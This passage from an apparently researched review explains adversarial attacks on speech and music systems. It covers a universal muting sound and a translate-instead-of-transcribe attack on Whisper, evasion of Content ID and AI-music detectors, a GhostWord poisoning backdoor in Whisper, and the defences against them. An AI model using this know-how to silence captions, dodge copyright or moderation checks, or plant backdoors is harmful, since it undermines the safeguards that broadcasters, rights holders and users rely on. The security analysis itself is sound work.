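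The result changed when the target was almost the same as the original transcript. When the target was the recogniser's second-ranked transcript, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" instead of "Mary had a little lamb", transfer worked for 6.5% of the quieter perturbations and 40% of the louder ones. With the third-ranked transcript, it worked for 3% and 31%.

The one known exception was *CommanderSong*. Its songs, made to attack Kaldi, also fooled a product from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, though not DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that iFLYTEK was using a modified version of the same Kaldi model.

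The comparison with images is somewhat unfair, because an attack in a typical test of transfer between image classifiers only has to produce any wrong label, or one of a few. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, tested whether attacks on speech recognisers transfer poorly because their targets are so precise. They forced a classifier of tiny photographs to rank several labels in a chosen order. With one label, more than 30% of the attacks transferred. With longer orders this fell to about 10%, the level of chance, although the attacks still worked over 95% of the time on the original model. They also tried a simpler target on speech recognisers, adding only the word "But" to the start of a transcript, and 18% of those attacks transferred.

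Olivier and colleagues then found a family of recognisers for which whole sentences did transfer. These models use self-supervised learning, in which they first learn from untranscribed recordings by predicting hidden parts of the sound from the rest. They then train on transcribed speech. The researchers used two such models together to make 85 adversarial examples from audiobook recordings, and tested the examples on 12 other models. Each perturbation had about a thousandth of the recording's energy.

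| Recogniser | Self-supervised training on | Match with target | Word error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-XLarge | Audiobooks | 80.9% | 100% |
| Five other models | Audiobooks | 50.4% to 66% | 100% |
| WavLM-Base | Audiobooks and other speech | 21.7% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2-Large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 100% |
| M-CTC-Large | None | 7.5% | 76.4% |
| Speech2Text | None | 7.3% | 63.3% |
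| SpeechBrain CRDNN | None | 5.9% | 86.4% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 6.5% | 90.6% |

The third column is one minus the word error rate measured against the target, so 80.9% means that about four words in five were right. Carlini and Wagner's success rate instead counts sentences that match exactly. The last column is capped at 100%.

The four models without self-supervised training seem safe only from attacks that aim for a particular sentence. Olivier and colleagues say that these models "partially resist" the untargeted attack, but their word error rates under attack were between 63% and 91%, and for three of them the normal rate was below 4%. Nobody could publish captions with that many errors. Abdullah and colleagues had counted only exact targets, so their thousands of failures don't show whether the attacks did this kind of damage. In 2017, Cisse and colleagues had played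 a few clips made on their own network to the Google Voice application, which transcribed "Her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted".

A further comparison suggests that self-supervised training makes a model more vulnerable to transferred attacks. Two versions of Wav2Vec2 had nearly the same word error rate on normal speech, about 11%, but only one had self-supervised training. Under attacks transferred from larger pretrained models, about 43% of the characters in the self-supervised version's output matched the target. The match was only 7% to 11% for the other version, less than two unrelated sentences typically have in common.

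Olivier and colleagues propose that a model that only has to transcribe can rely on a few of the clues in speech, and two models may rely on different ones. A model that has to predict the sound itself must learn nearly all of them, so two such models have more in common for an attack to exploit. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the results in the table, where transfer was weaker to models pretrained on other recordings.

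Attackers who only want to stop transcription can also do without gradients. In *Attacks as Defenses*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) wanted recordings that people could understand but no software could transcribe, for the tests that websites use to keep out bots. Of the 20 published attacks they compared, only the untargeted Kenansville attack passed their first experiments, because it transferred well. It uses signal processing to exploit differences between human hearing and the recogniser's preprocessing. Adding noise to the recording before transcribing it defeated even this attack.

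### Which of these recognisers remain, and what follows for captions

*Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) divides neural speech recognisers into hybrids such as Kaldi, CTC models such as DeepSpeech, and attention models such as Lingvo. It describes a shift from hybrids to the other two, which learn the whole task in a single network.

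Broadcasters and caption suppliers seldom disclose which type of system they use, so it is hard to say how many hybrids are still in use. Attention-based systems have the clearest link to current media work because they include Whisper, which researchers have tested on BBC recordings. DeepSpeech and the 2019 version of Lingvo are mainly of historical interest.

The early attacks settled the doubt of 2017 by showing that someone with a recogniser's weights can make it write an arbitrary sentence while listeners hear the original. They are much weaker evidence that an outsider could put a chosen sentence into a broadcaster's captions. Most of them used read speech or short commands rather than broadcast sound with several speakers, music and crowd noise. The attacker would also need the broadcaster's model, or a closely related self-supervised one, and a perturbation that survives every conversion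 between the upload and the recogniser. An editor who watches the clip with the sound on would probably notice a caption unrelated to the speech.

Ruined or missing captions are a more plausible danger than captions chosen by an attacker. They require no exact target, and untargeted attacks damaged transcripts even on recognisers where attempts to force a chosen sentence failed. Erasing speech also took a quieter perturbation than any other goal Carlini and Wagner tried. In an archive, an empty transcript may go unnoticed for longer than a false one, because clips without speech are normal.

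## Whisper and BBC recordings: a short sound that stops transcription

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Muting Whisper* that playing 0.64 seconds of faint noise before a clip usually makes the speech recogniser Whisper return an empty transcript. They computed the noise from audiobooks, and it worked almost as well on BBC television. The same noise works on nearly all recordings, whereas Carlini and Wagner computed a new perturbation to erase the speech in each recording.

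OpenAI released Whisper in late 2022 and made its weights public. The BBC has since used it to subtitle radio programmes. The evidence here is more direct than for DeepSpeech or Lingvo because it combines a recogniser in current media use with real broadcast recordings, though it isn't a test of a broadcaster's own system.

### How Whisper decides that it has finished

Whisper's decoder writes a transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before the first word, the software gives the decoder several special tokens that stand for no sound. One marks the start, another names the language, and a third sets the task, which is either transcription or translation into English. The decoder then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one, and repeats the process with that token added to what it has already written. If x is the sound and y₁, y₂ and so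 on are the tokens, the probability of a whole transcript is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

The vocabulary also contains an end-of-text token. When the decoder picks it, the software stops and returns whatever text exists by then.

Suppose somebody in a clip says "The river has burst its banks". At the first step, the decoder might give "The" a probability of 70% and the end-of-text token far less than 1%. The end-of-text token normally becomes the most likely choice only after "banks". If something makes it the most likely choice at the first step, the transcript is empty, even if the person speaks clearly.

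Muting therefore requires control of only one token instead of a whole sentence, and that token is the same for every recording. This probably helps explain why a single sound can work on so many recordings.

### One sound for every clip

Raina and colleagues looked for a segment s that makes the end-of-text token the most likely first output across many recordings x₁, x₂ and so on:

maximise over s: P(y₁ = end | s, x₁) × P(y₁ = end | s, x₂) × …  with  ‖s‖∞ ≤ 0.02

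"s, x₁" means that the segment plays before the recording. Whisper takes 16,000 samples a second, so the 0.64-second segment consists of 10,240 numbers. The researchers adjusted only these numbers, using gradients computed through the whole of Whisper, and left the model's weights unchanged. After each step, they clipped any value beyond the limit back to the limit, as in projected gradient descent. They used 5.3 hours of audiobooks to compute a separate segment for each model. Computing each one took between half an hour and 8.4 hours on one graphics card.

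The limit of 0.02 caps the segment's peak at 2% of full volume. The segment spreads its energy fairly evenly over all frequencies, so it probably sounds like static. Raina and colleagues call it imperceptible but report no listening test. Schönherr and colleagues hid their perturbations under louder sounds, but this segment plays before the speech, with nothing to mask it. A listener with headphones may well hear it, although half a second of hiss at the start of a phone video would hardly seem suspicious.

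### Results on BBC television

The researchers tested eight models, an English-only and a multilingual version in each of four sizes, on four sets of English recordings: more audiobooks, TED talks, short sentences read by volunteers, and BBC television from the Multi-Genre Broadcast (MGB) collection. MGB's training material alone covers seven weeks of output from four channels, about 1,600 hours. The table compares the audiobooks with the BBC clips, and the last column gives Whisper's ordinary word error rate on the BBC clips.

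| Whisper model | Parameters | Audiobook clips muted | BBC clips muted | Word error rate on BBC clips, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, English-only | 39 million | 99.7% | 99.9% | 24.5% |
| Tiny, multilingual | 39 million | 99.6% | 99.3% | 29.5% |
| Base, English-only | 74 million | 99.0% | 99.0% | 19.7% |
| Base, multilingual | 74 million | 99.5% | 99.5% | 22.0% |
| Small, English-only | 244 million | 98.6% | 98.3% | 14.1% |
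| Small, multilingual | 244 million | 98.7% | 93.5% | 15.0% |
| Medium, English-only | 769 million | 99.5% | 99.7% | 12.4% |
| Medium, multilingual | 769 million | 97.8% | 96.4% | 12.3% |

A clip counts as muted only if its transcript contains no words. Without the segment, no model returned an empty transcript for any clip. Random noise in place of the segment had no effect on the audiobooks, so muting depends on the segment's exact values.

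Television is much harder for Whisper to transcribe than audiobooks, on which its word error rate was between 5.6% and 15%. The short adversarial sound still stopped transcription of television almost as easily. Music and background noise make the words less clear, but they come after the adversarial sound and did little to weaken its effect.

The BBC clips were very short, however, averaging 8.9 words, or perhaps three or four seconds of speech, and the attack failed mostly on long clips. With the multilingual medium model, the audiobook clips that the attack muted had transcripts of about 17 words without the attack, while those it failed to mute had 43. The attack still shortened the average transcript in this second group from 43 words to 25, mostly through missing words rather than wrong ones.

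To see why some attempts failed, Raina and colleagues measured how strongly the first output token responded to tiny changes in the segment and in the speech. When the attack on the medium model succeeded, the response to the segment was about 24 times as strong as the response to the speech. When it failed, the response to the speech was about 2.6 times as strong as the response to the segment. This fits the idea that the first token is determined by whichever of the two has the stronger influence, but it doesn't explain why the attack tends to fail on long clips.

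### Whole programmes

Whisper processes sound in 30-second windows. A shorter clip fits into one window, and the software splits anything longer into several. If the flooded-bridge video from the opening section ran for 25 seconds, one segment could leave it with no transcript at all. An hour-long programme has about 120 windows, and a segment at the beginning falls only in the first. Unless losing that window affects the transcription of the next, the rest of the programme should be transcribed normally, and less than 1% of the whole would be missing.

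Raina and colleagues did not test this, so their results don't show what happens in later windows, or whether a segment works in the middle of a window rather than at the start. The results are also a poor guide to the success rate in a full window. At 150 words a minute, 30 seconds of continuous speech contain 75 words, more than eight times as many as the average BBC clip and well into the range where muting often failed.

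The BBC's published use of Whisper involves long programmes made by its own staff. In August 2024 it began a three-month trial of subtitles in its audio app, BBC Sounds. LBC's *BBC Sounds launches trial of generative AI-powered subtitles* (2024) names Whisper as the tool behind them. According to Radio World's *BBC Sounds begins AI powered subtitles trial* (2024), BBC Sounds produces 27,000 hours of content a month, too much to subtitle manually at an affordable cost. In Raconteur's *How BBC Sounds is using GenAI to boost accessibility in audio*, Andrew McParland, a BBC research engineer who also helped create the MGB collection, describes a "step-change" in transcription quality with Whisper. The BBC later extended the trial to programmes including The Archers, according to a copy of its statement on an unofficial mirror site.

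An outsider would find it hard to get a chosen sound into the first second of The Archers. IBC reports that a member of the editorial team also reviewed each transcript in the trial before publication, and that person would be very unlikely to miss an empty one. Muting is a greater risk where software transcribes material from the public and nobody reads the result, as may happen in an archive. Raina and colleagues warn about moderation systems that search transcripts for hate speech.

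These accounts don't say which size of Whisper the BBC chose, or whether it adapted the model to its own programmes. It is also uncertain how many commercial captioning products use Whisper.

### Other models and languages

An attacker needs to know the model, because muting segments don't transfer between models. A segment computed for the multilingual tiny model muted none of the clips on the base, small and medium models, and the medium model's segment muted none on the three smaller ones. The attack is white-box, but Whisper's weights are public, so an attacker can compute a segment for every published size and then only has to guess which one a newsroom uses.

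The tests did not include the largest Whisper model, which has 1.55 billion parameters, but there is little reason to assume it would be safe. Although larger models were somewhat harder to mute when the researchers made the segment shorter or quieter, the English-only medium model still failed on 99.5% of audiobook clips at the normal settings.

Raina and colleagues' explanation for the lack of transfer is only partly convincing. They argue that "zoo" sounds the same to every model, whereas the end-of-text token has no real sound, so each model has its own artificial one. As evidence, they compare the token's position relative to ordinary words in each model's vocabulary. Its position shifted by 12.13 between the English-only tiny and base models, compared with 3.50 for a typical word, so by their criterion no sound should mute both. Yet a segment they computed on the tiny, base and small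 models together muted the tiny model on 98.4% of clips and the base model on 99.1%, though it had no effect on the small model. None of their joint segments muted more than two models.

The attack was also much less reliable when Whisper translated foreign speech into English. The researchers reused the segments learnt on English transcription, with these success rates:

| Multilingual model | French | German | Russian | Korean |
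|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| Base | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Small | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| Medium | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

The test changed both the task and the language, so it can't show which change protected the larger models. The 10.5% for French also understates the damage. The medium model's output averaged 13 words, compared with 25 in the reference translations, so many translations that weren't empty had probably lost much of their content. It isn't known whether a segment computed on French speech would work better.

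### Muting, ordinary mistakes and invented text

Whisper makes many mistakes without an attacker. On the BBC clips, even the medium models got about one word in eight wrong. Whisper also sometimes writes fluent sentences that nobody spoke, typically over silence or noise. Because the model does this on its own, an editor who finds an invented sentence in a subtitle file has no particular reason to suspect an attack.

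Muting, by contrast, removes words and adds almost none, even in clips where it only partly succeeds. In those clips, added words amounted to 0.4% of the length of the normal transcript with the tiny multilingual model and 2.7% with the medium one.

An empty transcript for a clip full of speech is a useful warning that software can detect. Whisper includes a check for windows without speech, and Raina and colleagues confirmed that it did not classify any of the attacked clips as silent. A system that recorded both the transcript and the result of this check could find clips with speech but no transcribed words and send them to a person to review. This would help less with a clip that loses only half its words, or with an attack designed to fool the speech check too.

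### Making Whisper translate instead of transcribe

An uploader can't change the token that sets Whisper's task, but sound alone can override it. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) looked for an audio segment that makes the model translate when its operator has asked for a transcript. They first had Whisper translate each training clip normally, then adjusted the segment until the same translation became likely in transcription mode.

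They tested only the multilingual medium model. In the table, the probability of English is a language detector's average estimate of how likely the output is to be English. BLEU measures how closely the text matches a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| French speech | Length of segment | Peak limit | Probability of English | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, no attack | none | none | 0% | 0.4 |
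| Transcription, weak attack | 0.64 s | 0.02 | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Transcription, medium attack | 0.64 s | 0.2 | 62.4% | 11.0 |
| Transcription, strong attack | 5.12 s | 2.0 | 98.2% | 17.5 |
| Translation, no attack | none | none | 100% | 17.4 |

The output was almost always either entirely French or entirely English. A stronger segment switched more clips but did not produce mixtures.

The strong attack is conspicuous. It lasts more than five seconds, and if full volume is 1, its limit of 2.0 is twice what an ordinary audio file can store, so it is effectively no limit. The weak attack, held to the same length and loudness as the muting segment, switched fewer than half the clips.

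With other languages, the strong attack still produced English, but not always a good translation. The German translations scored 13.0 BLEU, compared with 18.9 in normal translation mode, and the Russian ones scored 10.4, compared with 14.6. In the Portuguese example from the opening section, a successful attack would mean that the translation model received English text instead of Portuguese. An editor would notice quickly, but the error might go unnoticed in an archive that indexes speech in the original language. English programmes are safe from this attack because Whisper translates only into English.

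### Predicting the next words of live speech

An attacker can use a universal perturbation against live captions, but it isn't tailored to what the speaker is saying. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare an attack in advance and still adapt it to the speech, by using a language model to predict what the speaker would say.

Their system records one to four seconds of speech and transcribes it. The language model Llama 3 then predicts up to 15 further tokens. A separate network combines the recording, the transcript and the predicted text to generate a perturbation for the next three seconds. The perturbation has 1% of the energy of the speech. The researchers trained this network with full access to the recogniser wav2vec 2.0. At best, the attack raised the word error rate from 2% to 35.6%.

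That figure applies only if the perturbation is ready as soon as the listening ends, but the system needed 0.6 seconds on average to produce one. With no delay, the average word error rate over the four listening times was 27.9% with text and 15.6% for the same network without it. With a half-second delay, the averages were 19.2% with text and 17.1% without, and with a one-second delay they were 17.0% and 14.2%. With these more realistic delays, the language model added only two or three percentage points.

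It is also doubtful that the predictions helped by being correct. When Xie and colleagues replaced the predicted words with the recogniser's own transcript of the words to come, the best case dropped from 35.6% to 23.5%. They accept that the advantage doesn't depend on the prediction matching the speech, but the reason for it remains unclear.

Perturbations made for other recognisers had little effect on Whisper, leaving the small model's word error rate within about 1.5 points of its normal 4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's decoder can repair a damaged passage from its context, and that training on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio makes the model less sensitive to local distortion. But they never trained the generator against Whisper, so the result shows that these perturbations transferred poorly and provides little evidence about an attack built for Whisper. They also added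 the perturbations digitally instead of playing them in a room.

### Filters, second opinions and resynthesised speech

Raina and colleagues propose transcribing each recording with several different models, though they consider this expensive and say that few systems do it. Their results support the idea, because a segment made for one model had no effect on the others they tried. A second model doesn't have to be very accurate to reveal that the first has missed a whole speech. Running one on 27,000 hours of audio a month would add greatly to the computing bill, but a newsroom could reserve it for material from outside.

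A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, is a less demanding defence. Shen (2025) suggests it in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, after finding that muting segments for the smaller models can be even less audible and still work almost as well. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the filter's effect on a muting segment and on a new attack of their own, using audiobooks and the small Whisper model. The table gives word error rates.

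| Defence | No attack | Muting segment | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training, four versions | 5.7% to 5.9% | 5.9% to 6.1% | 67.2% to 71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 7.5% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard, which transforms the audio | 6.8% | 7.6% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure, which regenerates the audio | 6.2% | 6.8% | 70.9% |
| PVP Vote | 4.8% | 79.5% | 78.6% |

Most of the defences almost completely cancelled the muting segment's effect, but lowered normal accuracy by one or two points. However, Liao and colleagues had computed the segment for the unprotected model and did not recompute it with a defence in place. The column therefore does not show how well the defences would work against an adaptive attack, which would take them into account.

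The new attack slightly changes a series of features that describe the sounds in the speech, instead of adding noise to the recording. A self-supervised model, WavLM, extracts these features, and a vocoder, which is software that generates speech from such features, builds a new recording from the changed ones. This is a broader kind of perturbation than the one used so far, because the limit applies to the features. Individual audio samples may change a great deal as long as the speech sounds the same.

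Ten volunteers listened to the altered clips. They could not tell 86% of them from the originals, and when they wrote down what they heard, their word error rate was 5.5%. Whisper's word error rate was only 6.6% when the researchers left out the part of the computation designed to cause transcription errors, so rebuilding the speech was not what caused Whisper's transcription to fail.

They had prepared the clips using only the small Whisper model, without considering any defence. The same clips still caused word error rates of 53% on the unprotected large model and 40% and 42% on two self-supervised recognisers, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. Running a second recogniser would therefore help less here than against muting, because its transcript might be badly damaged too. If the two models make different mistakes, comparing their transcripts could at least show that something is wrong.

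In a small trial with 100 sentences played through a loudspeaker and recorded by phones, transcripts of the altered speech had a word error rate of 78%, compared with 7% for unaltered speech. This suggests that the attack depends less on exact sample values than early attacks that failed when played aloud, but the evidence is preliminary because all the recordings came from one indoor setting.

### Adapted versions of public models

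A broadcaster may train Whisper further on its own programmes or language and keep the new weights private. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, tested how well this secrecy protects against attack. They adapted four public speech recognition models to Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, computed untargeted perturbations on the original models, and applied them to the adapted versions. Each perturbation had at most about one five-hundredth of the recording's power. The adapted models' average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

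Whisper's sizes were trained separately, so the lack of transfer between them is a poor guide to how an adapted model behaves. An adapted model starts from the public weights and evidently keeps most of their weaknesses. Nafez and colleagues report that the problem persisted after further training on up to 1,000 hours of speech. They did not use a muting segment, so it is uncertain whether one made for public Whisper would also silence an adapted copy.

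Their defence, TransferBreaker, is a form of adversarial training that concentrates on attacks an outsider can compute without the private weights. For each recording x with correct transcript y, it minimises

L(f(x), y) + 4 · L(f(x + δ), y) + 2.5 · (1/d) · ‖h(x + δ) − h₀(x)‖²

Here f is the private model, L is its transcription loss and δ is a perturbation. Half the time δ comes from the public model alone, and the other half from a mixture of both models' gradients. In the last term, h is the private model's internal representation of the sound, h₀ is the public model's, and d is the number of values compared. This term penalises the private model when a perturbation pushes its representation away from the one the public model gives the clean recording.

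The next table gives word error rates for the two Whisper models in the study, with attacks computed on the public versions.

| Model and language | Ordinary adaptation, clean | Ordinary adaptation, attacked | Usual adversarial training, attacked | TransferBreaker, clean | TransferBreaker, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, Polish | 9.6% | 86.7% | 44.0% | 12.0% | 24.2% |
| Medium, Portuguese | 12.5% | 83.6% | 42.9% | 15.1% | 21.7% |
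| Medium, Arabic | 24.7% | 110.0% | 58.4% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Large V3 Turbo, Polish | 9.6% | 68.4% | 32.2% | 11.8% | 20.8% |
| Large V3 Turbo, Portuguese | 12.6% | 75.8% | 45.3% | 12.7% | 19.3% |
| Large V3 Turbo, Arabic | 24.9% | 106.1% | 52.6% | 26.3% | 38.0% |

The protection barely affected accuracy on clean speech for Portuguese with Large V3 Turbo. For Polish with the medium model, it raised the error rate on clean speech by a quarter, from 9.6% to 12.0%. A broadcaster would see that increase on every programme, whether or not anyone attacked it.

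Nafez and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knows the method, uses it to train a substitute model on other recordings, and computes perturbations on that substitute. In Polish and Portuguese, the attack raised the word error rate of the three protected models they tested to between 37% and 49%. Captions with that many errors are unusable, but a simpler attack did much more damage to ordinary adapted models.

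A second defence from October 2026, by a group that shares several members with the first, is further from captioning. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, train a speech model once so that perturbations barely move its internal representations, then add a simple classifier for each task. If an attack moves the representation of a recording by r, and the nearest boundary with another label lies at a distance m, the label can't change as long as

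‖r‖ < m

The first stage of training makes r smaller in all the model's layers, and the second makes m larger. With Wav2Vec2, accuracy at identifying speakers under attack rose from 0.5% to 37.7%, while accuracy on clean recordings dropped from 87.6% to 83.6%. The evaluation was stricter than Liao and colleagues' test of the muting segment, because the attackers knew the defence and a recording counted as correct only if the model labelled it correctly under all four attacks. But all four tasks required only a single label per recording, and the study did not test Whisper or any transcription task.

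These defences do not address tampering that happens before the broadcaster gets the model. *GhostWord* (2026) describes a backdoor that an attacker plants in a recogniser by poisoning its training data and later activates with a trigger in the sound. In one test on Whisper, the trigger worked in 90.8% of attempts, and in 86.0% after further training on clean recordings. This is poisoning rather than an adversarial example, so filtering uploads may not protect a newsroom that downloads an adapted version of Whisper from an unknown source.

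## Music and copyright checks: attacks that survive audio compression

A rights check on the flooded-bridge clip has to identify the exact recording playing on the shop radio from among millions, even with people talking over it. The usual method is audio fingerprinting, the database matching mentioned in the opening section. *Enhancing Neural Audio Fingerprint Robustness to Audio Degradation for Music Identification* (2025) lists broadcast monitoring among the uses of fingerprinting.

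### Peaks, hashes and database matching

Shazam, a phone app that identifies songs, published the best-known design in 2003. The software computes a spectrogram and keeps only its peaks, the points that are louder than everything near them in time and frequency. Noise and poor equipment disturb these peaks less than they disturb quieter points.

It then combines pairs of peaks into hashes, short numbers used as lookup keys. A peak at 440 Hz followed half a second later by one at 660 Hz gives the same hash wherever in the song the sample begins. The database stores each hash with the song it came from and its position there. If 40 hashes from a clip occur in one song, all 72 seconds later in the song than in the clip, the match is almost certainly right, because accidental matches scatter over many songs and positions.

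An attacker can therefore evade detection by moving or removing enough peaks, without making the song unrecognisable. The number needed depends on the operator's threshold for declaring a match. Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, point out that this threshold has to be set cautiously. Nearly all uploads match no registered recording, so a system that acted on uncertain matches would block a great deal of legitimate material.

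### The 2019 test on AudioTag and YouTube's Content ID

A gradient attack needs a model in which small changes to the sound produce small, measurable changes in a loss. Peak-finding doesn't look like one, since a point either is a peak or isn't. Saadatpanah and colleagues rebuilt the Shazam method as a small neural network. One layer smooths the sound, a second computes the spectrogram, and a third finds local maxima. If ψ(x) is a grid with a 1 at every peak and a 0 elsewhere, the number of peaks that the altered song shares with the original is

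shared peaks = Σ ψ(x) · ψ(x + δ)

They replaced this count with a smooth approximation that uses the spectrogram's actual values, so they could compute a gradient back to the audio samples. Against their own network, they could remove 99% of the peaks with a change they describe as unnoticeable.

That attack was brittle because it only had to move a peak by one cell of the grid, which would barely affect a commercial service that used a different grid. The researchers therefore changed the loss to push each peak well away from its old position. They also made a "remix" version that pulls the fingerprint towards another song, which adds new frequencies and sounds more natural.

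They tested both versions on 30-second fragments of two hits, Stevie Wonder's "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" and Kesha's "Tik Tok". The targets were AudioTag, a free music recognition website, and Content ID, the system YouTube uses to find registered recordings in uploaded videos. Both services recognised the originals, but neither recognised the altered versions.

Evading Content ID took a larger change than evading AudioTag. On a scale where the recording spans 0 to 1, the largest change to any sample was 0.03 for AudioTag and 0.10 for Content ID. If silence lies in the middle of that scale, these changes are 6% and 20% of the highest possible peak, or about −24 and −14 decibels. The mean in Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech was −31 decibels. Saadatpanah and colleagues call the AudioTag change hard to notice and the Content ID change "quite noticeable", although the songs remained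 immediately recognisable. They report no listening test.

Random noise also defeated the services, at 0.12 for AudioTag and 0.32 for Content ID. The calculated perturbation was only three or four times as efficient as noise, compared with nearly 390 times for the linear model in the opening section. Black-box attacks that rely on transfer normally lose some of this advantage, but such a small one suggests that much of the effect on Content ID came from plain damage to the recording.

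This is direct evidence from a system that platforms and rights holders rely on, and the perturbation survived any re-encoding YouTube applied before matching. But two songs are too few to estimate a success rate, and the result describes Content ID as it was in 2019. The result also covers only evasion. The remix version imitated another song's fingerprint, but the paper doesn't report that either service matched it to that song, so it doesn't show that an attacker could trigger a false copyright claim.

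Later fingerprinting research has mostly studied ordinary damage to recordings. In *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built fingerprints on large networks already trained on music and tested them on recordings altered by speed or pitch changes, compression and filtering. These fingerprints consistently outperformed those from networks trained from scratch, but this is weak evidence that they would resist a deliberate attack. *MAIA* (2025) describes an attack that regenerates the most influential segments of a piece with adversarial changes, but it targets genre classification and cover-song identification, which are looser tasks than recognising an exact recording.

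### Detecting music made by AI

Streaming services now also check whether a generator such as Suno or Udio made a track. The detectors they use for this have no reference recording to match. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) compared 11 such detectors, two of them commercial, on altered AI-generated tracks. They computed the adversarial version using projected gradient descent on two detectors, M5 and RawNet2, whose input is the raw audio samples. The table shows the share of AI-generated tracks that some of the detectors classified as human-made.

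| Detector | MP3 | AAC | Pitch or time change | Random noise | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 15.2% | 1.9% | 26.2% | 2.1% | 92.4% |
| RawNet2 | 6.0% | 5.1% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 88.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.2% | 0.6% | 17.0% | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| AST | 24.9% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| Deezer's published method | 12.3% | 7.7% | 93.6% | 19.6% | 26.4% |
| Ircam Amplify (commercial) | 63.6% | 26.2% | 42.1% | 46.2% | 79.4% |

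Liu and colleagues conclude that the attack transferred weakly to detectors that work from spectrograms, such as ConvNeXt and AST. Their discussion of transfer leaves out the commercial detectors, whose figures look worse. Ircam Amplify missed 28.9% of unaltered tracks, about 42% after a loudness adjustment alone, and 79.4% after the attack. The researchers had no access to its weights, so unless the adversarial change was much stronger than the random noise, this is a successful black-box attack on a commercial product. The other commercial service, Resemble AI, did worse than guessing on unaltered music, so its results under attack mean little.

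The 93.6% for Deezer's method required no gradients. The method looks for faint spectral peaks that the generators' upsampling layers leave at fixed frequencies, and playing a track faster or slower moves those peaks. An earlier Deezer paper, *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), had already found that simple detectors aren't naturally robust to manipulations missing from their training data. Further training on those manipulations restored high accuracy, but it helps only with manipulations that developers anticipate.

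Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, a collaboration with Deezer's researchers, built the resistance into the detector instead. Playing a track a times as fast multiplies every frequency f by a, and on a logarithmic scale

log(a · f) = log a + log f

so the whole pattern of peaks slides sideways without changing shape. Their detector slides a learned pattern along the scale and takes the best fit, and the position of that fit also reveals the speed change. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of AI tracks found with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. On speed-changed tracks from Suno v5, the older method scored 0.675 even after training on such tracks, and the new one scored 0.986.

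The new detector's F1 fell to 0.279 under pitch shifting, though its AUC was 0.963. AI-generated tracks still mostly scored higher than human-made ones, but their scores were too low to reach the threshold. MeVer showed the same pattern under HopSkipJump with JPEG compression. Dugelay and colleagues did not test codec compression.

AI-music detectors can fail on broadcast audio even without an attacker. In the most realistic test, *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring*, López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues (2026) collected 40 hours of real television containing known AI-generated or human-made tracks. A detector trained on clean music had an F1 of 0.992 on clean tracks and 0.186 on television. Training on music mixed with speech raised the television score only to 0.472.

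An AI-generated track entered the collection only if five detectors, including the clean-trained one, had all recognised its original version, so all the misses come from how television altered the music. *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring* (2026), an earlier study with simulated television sound, attributes such misses to speech over the music and short excerpts. Loss of high frequencies is not the main cause, because the detector reduced the clean tracks to the same 8,000 samples a second and still recognised them.

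Fingerprinting worked better on the same material. López-Ayala and colleagues used a peak-based fingerprint to find their tracks in an archive covering more than 4,200 television channels, all stored at low quality. Their collection contains only the broadcasts that the fingerprint found, so it can't show what share of broadcasts it missed, but it does show that peaks often survive both speech and heavy compression.

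### Why compression looked like a defence

Nearly all sound in media passes at least once through a lossy codec such as MP3, AAC or Opus. These codecs discard detail that a listener is unlikely to hear, and a faint adversarial perturbation is that kind of detail. Schönherr and colleagues, who used the MP3 standard's hearing thresholds to help hide their perturbations, suggested that MP3 compression might therefore remove them.

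Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020), in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*, tested the idea on ESPnet, an open-source speech recogniser. They used a gradient-sign attack and measured the character error rate, which is the word error rate counted in letters. For a recogniser trained on uncompressed speech, the results were:

| Input | Character error rate |
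|---|---|
| Original speech | 17.8% |
| Attack applied to the recogniser's input features | 70.5% |
| Same attack converted back into sound | 62.2% |
| Same sound after MP3 compression at 24 kilobits per second (kbit/s) | 57.4% |

MP3 therefore recovered 4.8 points out of more than 44. Converting features to sound, a separate step from MP3 compression, had already recovered 8.3. Andronic and colleagues acknowledge that MP3 did not restore the original transcription. They also found that MP3 made transcripts of ordinary noisy speech worse in every case, so the small improvement under attack is specific to adversarial noise. But most of their perturbations were loud enough to hear, so this is a poor test of whether MP3 removes inaudible ones.

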